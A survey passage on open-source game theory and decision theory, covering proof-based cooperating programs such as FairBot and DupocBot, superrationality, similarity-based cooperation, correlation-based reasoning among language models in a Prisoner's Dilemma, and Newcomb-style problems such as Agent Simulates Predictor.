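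Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that their theorems would also hold for programs with suitable limits. But in 2022, Critch and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to produce limited versions of all the modal agents.

By then, Critch had proved the case of FairBot. His bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement P(*k*) about a number *k* and a length limit *f*(*k*) that grows with *k*. Suppose the system proves, for every *k*, that if P(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then P(*k*) is true. Then the system proves P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

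The proof system has to meet three conditions:

- It can describe every computable function.
- It can write the number *k* in a number of symbols proportional to log *k*, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a long expression need not be written out each time.

The limit *f*(*k*) also has to grow quickly enough, because proof length now matters in the third rule about provability. If P has a proof of *n* characters, the proof that such a proof exists may be longer. Critch writes 𝓔(*n*) for a length that is always enough for this second proof, and requires *f*(*k*) to grow faster than 𝓔 applied to any multiple of log *k*. He expects 𝓔(*n*) to be roughly proportional to *n* in practical theorem provers, in which case *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than log *k*.

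DupocBot easily satisfies this. Let P(*k*) be "DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy", and let *f*(*k*) be *k* itself. The proof has to include the limit, but even a limit of a trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write. DupocBot therefore cooperates with its copy for every *k* above the threshold.

Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it can find a proof that the other does, and must search through longer proofs when the opponent's source code is longer. If 𝓔(*n*) is proportional to *n*, the extra proof length must grow slightly faster than the length of the opponent's code. Any two programs that meet these conditions cooperate once both limits are large enough.

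The programs can also make random choices. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof. For large enough *k*, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or *q*² if their random choices are independent. When *q* is 0.95, both figures are about 90 percent.

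### A concrete proof system

Critch's theorem applies to any system that meets his conditions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a particular system and checks its results with Lean 4, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The system is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each move, and an extra axiom that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which is which. The paper measures the length of a proof in symbols.

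Because the axiom treats the two moves alike, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Duclaux and colleagues use this to work out what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem:

1. Swapping the two moves everywhere in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and the other way round.
2. If both programs are swapped, every search succeeds or fails as before, so both moves are swapped too.
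3. But swapping both programs only makes them change places. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of *k*.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DupocBot scores 5 against CupodBot, which scores 0. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this result, but they couldn't use the symmetry between the two moves to prove it because their proof checker might not have treated the moves alike. Duclaux and colleagues built this symmetry into their system and proved the result, but only for systems that have it.

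The Lean version is about 159,000 lines long. AI agents wrote most of it in about two months, but readers don't have to take the proofs on trust, because Lean checks every step. Readers still have to check that the ten basic definitions mean what they should.

About 96,000 of the lines establish the third rule about provability for proofs of limited length. Critch and colleagues had assumed that 𝓔(*n*) is proportional to *n*. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem. But this bound is too loose to show much about how large *k* must be. Ignoring constant factors, (log₂ *k*)¹⁶ is larger than *k* until *k* reaches about 3 × 10³². 𝓔(*n*) may be far smaller than the bound, but Duclaux and colleagues prove only that a threshold exists and do not calculate it.

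Computer checking also helps because informal reasoning about these programs often goes wrong. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They state that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against everyone for large enough *k*. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program defects also gives a proof of the condition that makes it defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

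### When a search has to be proved a failure

Duclaux and colleagues work out the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's match against its copy. The other nine outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

The problem arises when one program makes its move because its proof search failed, and the other has to prove that the search failed. One example is a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot. Against DupocBot it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that the program cooperates, which means proving in at most *k* symbols that a search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols finds nothing. Both cooperate if a short enough proof exists; otherwise DupocBot defects while the other program cooperates.

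A variant of the contrarian program shows that such proofs can't always be short enough. It searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make its conclusion false, so in a sound system the search fails. The program therefore defects, but no proof of that fact fits within *k* symbols.

In the nine open pairings, a short enough proof would also yield a proof, about *n* symbols long, that the system has no proof of a contradiction in *n* or fewer symbols. The system can prove this for any particular *n*, at least by checking every proof up to that length. The shortest such proof has at least *n*^ε symbols for some constant ε above zero, but logicians don't know whether about *n* symbols are enough.

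The same problem affects PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a version with the limit *k* on both of its checks, and show that it defects against a constant cooperator, as it should. But whether it cooperates with its copy or with DupocBot depends on the unsolved problem. The original PrudentBot could use the stronger system PA+1 to prove that a search fails. With limited proofs, the only substitute is a higher limit. The limited version of FairBot keeps its main property, but we don't know whether this version of PrudentBot does.

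### Knowing only part of the other program

In the models so far, each program reads its opponent's complete source code. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program receives only a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program in a fixed library. The belief depends on which program the opponent really is, but may not identify it with certainty.

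Each program decides whether it would cooperate with each possible opponent, then adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level of caution. Suppose a version of DupocBot assigns probability 0.6 to its opponent being DupocBot, 0.3 to a constant cooperator and 0.1 to a constant defector. It would cooperate with the first two, which together have probability 0.9, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 but not if its caution is 1. If it cooperates and the opponent is the defector, it is exploited, which can't happen to the original DupocBot.

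The library contains eight programs: DupocBot, CupodBot, a constant cooperator, a constant defector, and four programs that test their opponents by simulating them. Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's belief removes on average, where 0 means the belief gives no information about the opponent and 1 means it identifies the opponent exactly. They generate behavioural beliefs, which give more probability to programs that act like the real opponent, and syntactic beliefs, which give more to programs whose code has a similar structure.

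They calculate all the equilibria for each combination of transparency and caution. They also simulate populations that start with random mixtures of programs. In these simulations, programs that earn more than average become more common. The table shows the lowest transparency they tested, to the nearest hundredth, at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

| Caution | Behavioural beliefs | Syntactic beliefs |
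|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. Below them, none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural beliefs, the populations cycled, with mutual cooperation about 20 percent of the time. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency, including 1.

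These thresholds are specific to one small library, and the programs never have to handle an opponent from outside it. They also rest on an assumption about the unsolved problem, namely that the short proofs of failure don't exist. If those proofs do exist, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but each level of caution no longer has a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't depend on the library. If both players can always replace their program with one that makes any move they like, without changing what the opponent learns, and nobody randomises, then the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Information about an opponent therefore supports cooperation only if it reveals something about the move the opponent will make. For example, if a player can only test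 the other's program on a few inputs, the other can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects in the real game.

### The price of a proof

The programs described by Critch and colleagues search for proofs by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order. The time this takes grows exponentially with *k*. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ strings of 100 characters, and useful proofs are much longer than that. For this reason, Oesterheld has argued that grounded simulation is more efficient.

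Critch and colleagues reply that the programs don't have to search blindly. The theorems require only that a program finds a proof if there is one within the limit, in whatever order it searches. If two copies of DupocBot try the standard proof of mutual cooperation first, they can both stop in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run such a match using existing theorem-proving software, but they leave this as an open problem, along with how different the two programs could be. Starting with a ready-made proof saves time only against opponents that the proof fits.

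Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the players could also prepare the proof together in advance. Critch and colleagues suggest something similar for institutions. Two companies inspect each other's rules and staff, and establish that each will cooperate once it knows the other will. They then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Each company can see from the statement that the other will cooperate, so the prediction comes true without a contract or any means of enforcement.

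The programs' proof systems must also have enough in common, though they can contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues require a shared core in which Löb's theorem holds. Each program's system must prove everything the core proves, and the core must be able to prove that it does. In one of their examples, a FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent cooperates with another that assumes it is inconsistent.

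A program that cooperates under these conditions can still be exploited by a different opponent. Suppose an opponent cooperates if Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction and defects otherwise. The FairBot that assumes inconsistency would falsely conclude that this opponent cooperates, and would be exploited. An agent therefore needs a proof system that is sound and that overlaps with its opponent's.

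Finally, the opponent's code may be too hard to analyse. DupocBot defects against any program whose cooperation it can't prove within its limit, even if that program would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards people for writing programs that others can understand. But it also means defecting against opponents that are complicated for good reasons. The grounded program can run these opponents without having to analyse their code.

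An opponent may also resist proof deliberately, but this needn't hurt DupocBot. Suppose a contrarian program runs DupocBot on the contrarian's own text and does the opposite. If DupocBot found a proof that the contrarian cooperates, it would cooperate, the contrarian would defect, and the proof would be false. So DupocBot finds no proof and defects, and the contrarian cooperates. DupocBot fails to predict its opponent but earns 5, while the contrarian earns 0. Unpredictability does more harm when both programs would have been willing to cooperate. If they can't prove anything about each other in time, they both defect and earn 1 each instead of 3.

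## The view that being alike is enough

Simulation and proof take time and memory, and they require the other agent's program. An agent that knows it is facing a copy of itself may not need either method. By the time it finishes deliberating, it has run the same computation as the copy, so it learns the copy's choice by making its own. Supporters of this view disagree about how far it extends beyond exact copies, and critics deny that it gives anyone a reason to cooperate.

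### Exact copies

The self-recognising program of Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz is the simplest example. Duclaux and colleagues call it CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if text of opponent = text of CliqueBot: return cooperate
    otherwise: return defect
```

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* includes a pair of CliqueBots among its cooperative equilibria, because a player who submits any other text makes the opponent defect. Each CliqueBot compares the other program's text with its own instead of running it, and the comparison takes only about as many steps as the text has characters.

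Changing one character destroys this cooperation, even if the change is in a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. Critch, who calls the program IsMeBot, uses this example to show how fragile the equilibrium is. A more tolerant version could ignore comments, but it could not safely ignore every one-character change, because replacing "=" with "≠" produces a program that defects against its copies and cooperates with everyone else. By Rice's theorem, no general test can determine which changes affect a program's choices.

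### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied the idea to people who reason equally well but are not copies of each other. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he describes a letter he sent to twenty friends in 1983 for a magazine column. Each friend had to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57 in total, and if everyone defected, each would get $19.

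Hofstadter compares the problem to long division. A schoolgirl who divides 507 by 13 and gets 39 can be confident that a schoolboy in another county will get 39 too, although neither influences the other. If reasoning alone settles the dilemma, all rational players will reach the same answer. They will then each get $57 by cooperating or $19 by defecting, so they should cooperate. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, count on each other to be rational, count on each other to count on this, and so on. They don't have to work through this regress, because they only need to see that their situation is symmetric.

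Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. One of the cooperators had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He assumed he was typical and predicted that six or seven people would cooperate. He treated that number as fixed and calculated that defecting would earn him more. His prediction was accurate, but Hofstadter objects that he forgot the others could make the same calculation.

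Players who reason alike can still make different moves if they use chance. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a rich eccentric offers twenty leading thinkers a billion dollars for the asking, provided that exactly one of them asks. They can't communicate or share the money. If they all reason alike and leave nothing to chance, either all of them ask or none do, and nobody wins. Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and ask only if a particular number comes up.

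If each player asks with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one asks is 20*p*(1 − *p*)^19. This peaks at 0.95^19, or about 37.7 percent, when *p* is 1/20. Each player then has about a 1.9 percent chance of winning, worth almost $19 million on average. If the players really are alike and one whose roll fails asks anyway, thinking there is nothing to lose, the others whose rolls failed will do the same and the prize will be lost. Hofstadter adds that anyone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it.

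Being alike can also make players doubt each other. In a game invented by the mathematician Bob Wolf, twenty people each have a button, and anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter would hold back, while Wolf would push even if the others were logicians. If each of the other nineteen independently holds back with probability *r*, holding back earns 1,000*r*^19 dollars on average, which is more than $100 only if *r* is above about 89 percent. Hofstadter points out that a player who notices their own slight hesitation should expect it in everyone else, which makes pushing more attractive and so increases the hesitation.

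### Agents who are only similar

The computer scientist Gary Drescher defended a similar argument in his book *Good and Real*. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he argues that choosing means calculating what would be true if one acted in a certain way, which can include things the action does not cause. Two players who both solve the Prisoner's Dilemma correctly will make the same move, so each can reason that if it cooperated, the other would too. Drescher compares this to predicting someone's answer to a sum by doing the addition oneself.

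He then extends the argument to people who do not face each other. Suppose Ann can help Bob, who can't repay her, and Carol is in the same position towards Ann. If Ann and Carol reason alike, Ann has a reason to help Bob, because if she did, Carol would help her, even without hearing what Ann had done. Drescher admits that the argument assumes perfectly rational people who know this about each other. He hoped that a weaker connection between the choices of less rational people would still justify cooperation, but knew of no satisfactory treatment of this.

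Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, relies mainly on correlation instead of shared rationality. Two decisions are correlated if learning one should change what we expect of the other. In his version of Hofstadter's game, each of twenty players can either cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which earns the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. A player doesn't have to predict what any particular person will do. Cooperating is better if it raises the number of others the player expects to cooperate by more than 2.5, which is the same as raising each one's probability of cooperating by about 13 percentage points.

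Oesterheld doubts that this argument often matters on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. He applies it to a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to contain a vast number of agents. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. They could reduce it slightly further, a gain of 1 by their own standards, or do something worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art may live in a world full of both art and suffering, and could either add a little more art or greatly reduce the suffering. If the two agents' decisions are correlated, each has a reason to help the other.

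In a large enough universe, correlations between agents' decisions can matter even if they are weak and rare. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of agents have decisions unrelated to ours, but that a billion others are each 1 percent more likely to cooperate if we do. If we cooperate, we should then expect 10 million more cooperators. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists later work on the idea as "evidential cooperation in large worlds". This kind of cooperation requires only an estimate of how many agents decide as we do and what they value, whereas some forms of acausal trade depend on predicting a particular partner.

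### Programs that see only how different they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal model of partial likeness. Each player submits a program that receives a number for how different the two programs are, which may include some random error, but has no access to the other program's code.

In the main example, each player chooses a threshold for their program. Each program receives a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. It cooperates if that number is at or below its own threshold. If both programs cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

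Suppose the first player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is then 0.1, so the number each program receives lies between 0.1 and 1.1. The first program cooperates if its number is at most 0.9, which happens 80 percent of the time. The second still has a threshold of 1, so it cooperates 90 percent of the time. The first player gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.3 from the other's, so its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Lowering the threshold further reduces the average more, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Unlike with CliqueBot, a small difference between the programs reduces cooperation only slightly.

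Less cooperative equilibria exist too. In one, both thresholds are 0.5 and each program cooperates only half the time. If both thresholds are 0 or below, the programs always defect.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that gives each player at least what the other could limit it to. Full access to source code allows the same range of outcomes, and the result holds even if the measure's value can only be 0 or 1. But the proof uses a measure built for the desired outcome. Its value is 0 if both players submit the intended programs and 1 otherwise, so computing it in effect does the checking that CliqueBot would otherwise do itself.

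A second theorem covers more natural measures in games that treat both players alike and in which each payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two moves. The measure must also treat the players alike and be lowest for exact copies. Players must be able to make any move while appearing as different as possible. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff.

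Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each move is a mathematical function and players can cooperate to different degrees. Full mutual cooperation earns each player −1, and full mutual defection earns each −5. They trained two networks in turn, each to respond as well as possible to the other. In 26 runs from random starting networks, the players generally ended in mutual defection, scoring −5.26 on average.

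In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. In 26 of these runs, the two networks ended up partly cooperating. The average score over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. Learning to tell copies from random networks may also prepare a network poorly for an opponent trained to exploit others.

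### Whether correlation is a reason to act

Causal decision theorists such as Lewis accept that one player's choice can be evidence about another's, but deny that this is a reason to cooperate. Cases where acting on a correlation seems foolish support this view. Oesterheld discusses a hypothetical one from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In one study, 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. A second study finds that a gene causes both the abscesses and the habit, and that gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8 percent of chewers and 11 percent of non-chewers die. Everyone should therefore chew gum, even though chewing is evidence of having the gene.

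Oesterheld replies that chewing gum is linked to the disease because the gene causes both, while copies make matching decisions because the same algorithm produces them. A decision theory can take the second kind of link into account and ignore the first, and philosophers have proposed several that do. He also suggests that the gene probably works by making people crave gum. If so, someone who decides whether to chew by reasoning about the study learns little about their own genes from the decision.

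A causal decision theorist can also cooperate by committing in advance. If someone will be copied tonight and play against the copies tomorrow, a commitment made today affects what all of them do. But committing in advance doesn't help with distant agents who already exist. Causal decision theorists also have no reason to object to CliqueBot and the threshold programs, because a player who submits a different program changes the input to the opponent's program. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse the choice from the players' point of view to avoid the dispute. Their theorems therefore don't support cooperation between agents who receive no information about each other.

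In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues define an equilibrium for agents who do treat correlation as a reason. A player who changes its strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise to keep its current strategy. An equilibrium is a shared strategy that neither player expects to gain by changing. When *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when *b* is 1, the players must choose whichever shared strategy is best for both.

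With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is stable if *b* is at least 2/3. This corresponds to the limit of 1/3 on ε for two grounded programs, which copy a defection with probability 1 − ε. Mutual defection is stable only if *b* is at most 1/4. Unlike access to source code, sufficient likeness therefore removes the equilibrium of mutual defection, but only for players who already accept the reasoning that Lewis rejects.

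### Alike in which respect

Two agents can be alike in most ways and still differ in the decision that matters. Hofstadter's friends all received the same letter, and he considered them about equally bright, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. Dorothy Denning defected and her husband, Peter, cooperated, the reverse of what Hofstadter had predicted.

The number in Oesterheld and colleagues' model avoids this problem because it measures how differently the two programs handle the decision at hand, but a real measure may not. Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and never at 100. In further tests, scores based on the models' answers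 to moral dilemmas, science questions or personality tests had much the same effect. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. A model that cooperates because of such a score has no good evidence that its opponent will do the same.

Oesterheld admits that nobody has a general method for working out how strongly two decisions are correlated, but he thinks people often judge this well by looking at the reasons for a decision. For example, a player called Dennis might want everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". His reason is self-interest. The same reason would lead a similar player, Dana, to make an exception for Dana, so Dennis should expect others to defect too.

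Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld shows that this tendency must be very weak when averaged over all the pairs in a large group. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. Counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is about −0.013 for twenty agents.

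### Agents who notice the correlation

An agent that notices a correlation and cooperates because of it may thereby become less like agents that haven't noticed it. Oesterheld accepts that acting for a particular reason gives no evidence about agents who ignore that reason. For example, someone who plays against nineteen people known to laugh at superrationality should not expect them to cooperate. The argument therefore applies only among agents who have considered it and find it convincing. Oesterheld answers that even a tiny fraction of the agents in a vast universe is a great many, but this does not help two programs that meet once.

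Knowing too much about the other players also weakens the argument. Oesterheld imagines a player about to post a reply that says "cooperate". A postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells the player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The player's own choice is no longer useful evidence about theirs, so the reason to cooperate disappears. An agent that has accurately simulated its opponent is in the same position if the opponent's choice doesn't depend on its own prediction of what the agent will do. An agent may do better without such knowledge, since players who all receive such predictions will all defect.

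Oesterheld's solution is to follow the policy one would have committed to before hearing the prediction, an approach called updateless decision theory. A player who does this still cooperates after hearing from the postal worker and, if the prediction is right, earns $2 instead of the $7 from defecting. The policy is worth that cost only if enough other players reason the same way, so that the postal worker usually delivers a more favorable prediction.

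## Whether more computing power makes an agent better off

Oesterheld's postal worker example shows that knowing the other players' moves in advance can remove a reason to cooperate. An agent that can simulate the others can work out their moves without a postal worker. This helps in many games. For example, a program that can simulate a deterministic opponent wins every round of Matching Pennies. But in Newcomb's problem and some bargaining games, an agent can earn less because it can simulate the other side.

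### Agent Simulates Predictor

In April 2010, Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. He distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma discussed by Wei Dai and others. The agent can run the predictor from start to finish, but the predictor can only read the agent's code and reason about it.

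An agent that acts on everything it can calculate would proceed as follows:

1. It runs the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. The predictor's run has a fixed result, so the agent treats the contents of the box as settled, whatever it does next.
3. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor doesn't have to run the agent to foresee this. A short argument shows that the agent will take both boxes in either case, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

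The agent gets $1,000. A much simpler program that always takes one box would get $1,000,000, because the predictor could easily see what it does. The story contains no contradiction, since the predictor has found a shortcut to the correct prediction.

Slepnev formalised the problem in 2011 with two programs that search for proofs. The agent can search through much longer proofs than the predictor, but the predictor has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent. Without an axiom like this, the predictor could not prove what the agent will do. The agent can't have a matching axiom about the predictor's system. If it did, each system could prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem both would be inconsistent.

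### What each side can prove

Two further versions of Newcomb's problem show that the outcome depends on which side uses which proof system. One side searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic, however long. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but considers only proofs up to some large length *N*. The first side has more computing power, but the second has stronger axioms, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is true.

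The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent takes one box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

If ZFC can quickly prove that a program will finish, it can also quickly prove that the program gives a particular answer if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. Both versions rely on this fact. One direction holds because ZFC can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about the program's answer is true. The other holds because, if the program does give that answer, writing out the run step by step yields a proof in Peano arithmetic.

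Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic:

1. ZFC proves that the agent takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does.
2. The predictor fills the box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves this. So ZFC proves "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000".
3. The agent finds no proof that an action pays $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take that action and get something else, and ZFC would contradict itself.
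4. The agent therefore takes one box. Peano arithmetic can write out the agent's finite run, so the predictor finds its proof and fills the box.

Now swap the two systems:

1. The predictor's search is now limited, so Peano arithmetic can write out the predictor's run. The agent can therefore prove what the prediction is without considering its own choice.
2. If the prediction is "one box", the agent proves that taking both pays $1,001,000, and takes both.
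3. If the prediction is "both boxes", the agent proves that taking both pays $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better, so it again takes both.
4. ZFC has a short proof that covers both possibilities. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

In the first version, the agent knows the prediction only through the prediction's connection with the agent's own action. In the second, the agent has a separate proof that the box is empty, so it proves that taking one box would pay nothing. It has no proof that taking one box would pay $1,000,000.

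Swapping the systems changes both the amount of computing power and the strength of the axioms, so we can't tell from these two results which change makes the agent lose. The losing agent also can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. One could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes, because it has no reason to trust a prediction that it will take one.

### The number-writing game

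More predictive power can also be a handicap in bargaining. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev, though Wei Dai believes he devised it himself.

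One player is a human and the other is a program that can fully simulate the human. The human doesn't know exactly how the program works, but knows it predicts very well. The human writes 9, expecting the program to predict this and write 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. The program does write 1. Writing 10 would be riskier for the human, since the program would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

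The human has in effect moved first, and would get the same result by writing 9 where the program could see it and then leaving the room. A similar situation arises in the game of Chicken, in which two cars race towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. If one car has a rock on its accelerator, an opposing driver who sees the rock and wants to live will swerve and lose.

The better the program predicts, the safer it is for the human to write 9. Suppose the program predicts the human's number correctly with probability *p*, and otherwise writes a number that takes the total above 10. Writing 9 then earns the human 9*p* dollars on average, which is more than the $5 from an even split if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. If the program were known to be right only half the time, writing 9 would earn $4.50 on average, and the human would do better to write 5.

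An updateless agent might seem safe from this, because it chooses the policy it would have committed to in advance. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which a blackmailer can release a virus that will cost an agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper. But a blackmailer who can predict that the agent will refuse won't release the virus, so refusing is the better policy.

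The program in the number-writing game is also updateless, but it still writes 1. It chooses a policy by searching for proofs of the form "if I adopt this policy, I get this outcome", starting with the best outcomes. The policy covers its response to anything it observes, but it deduces the human's number from its own proofs while still choosing the policy. To avoid being exploited, it would have to commit to writing 5 before working out what the human will do.

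### A threat to defy predictions

An agent could try to keep itself from learning the prediction too early. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) proposes doing this with a rule based on the contrarian program. The agent threatens to act against certain predictions, which ensures that it never finds them.

He first applies the rule to an agent's predictions about itself. If an agent will take both boxes, every statement that begins "if I take one box" is true, including "if I take one box, I get nothing". An agent that finds this statement before a more sensible one will take both boxes, which makes the statement true.

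Vladimir_Nesov's agent runs its own proof system for a fixed number of steps and does the opposite of any prediction it finds about its own action. A sound system can't prove a prediction that the agent would then make false, so the agent finds none in those steps.

The number of steps has to be large enough. Suppose the agent has a proof of at most *L* symbols that taking one box pays $1,000,000. If it also had a proof of at most *L* symbols that taking one box pays nothing, it could combine the two into a proof, slightly longer than 2*L* symbols, that it won't take one box. The rule would then make it take one box, so the system would have proved something false. If the rule covers proofs of this combined length, a sound system therefore can't prove in *L* symbols or fewer that taking one box pays nothing.

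In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box, and predicts that it takes both if it finds none. The agent applies the rule to the predictor's answer by taking both boxes if it proves within its first *M* steps that the predictor will predict one box. Taking both would make that prediction false, so if both proof systems are sound, the agent finds no proof of the prediction in those steps. It may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have predicted one box, which gives it a reason to take one.

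In the comments, Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then predict that the agent takes both boxes. Vladimir_Nesov answered that the agent only has to avoid proving outright that the prediction is "one box", and can still prove what the prediction will be if it takes one box. Wei Dai objected that if the predictor does predict one box, writing out the steps of its computation proves this, and an agent that searches far enough will find the proof. Nesov replied that the agent makes its choice before searching that far.

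For example, the predictor might run for a million steps, and the agent might be able to run for a trillion but decide after 10,000. The agent would then choose long before it could finish simulating the predictor. This answers Wei Dai's objection, but it also means that the threat works only if the agent decides early. If the agent kept going until it had simulated the predictor, it would face Drescher's problem again.

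Other commenters raised difficulties that remain open. A longer period of protection changes the agent's code, which could lengthen the proofs that the period has to cover. Vladimir_Nesov agreed that this could happen and that the method needs a limit on proof length. Wei Dai also asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents whose choices it should avoid predicting. Nesov suggested that the agent might treat facts of every kind this way, but he had no complete decision procedure.

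He lists three open problems. The first is to turn his analysis of Agent Simulates Predictor into a proof that the agent takes one box and the predictor predicts this. The second is what happens if a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma applies the rule to its opponent's move. The third is whether facts in general can be made unpredictable in this way while remaining predictable given an assumption about the agent's own action.

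### Choosing a policy early

A more direct method is to choose a policy after a little thought and keep to it after thinking further. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes doing this with a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The probabilities are prices in a market where simple programs bet on which statements are true.

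Suppose the agent has time to run the inductor for *n* steps. It first runs the inductor for far fewer steps, such as log *n*, and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. The policy specifies what to do for every set of beliefs the inductor might have after *n* steps. The agent then runs the inductor for all *n* steps and follows the policy. Occasionally, it picks a policy at random to learn what different policies lead to.

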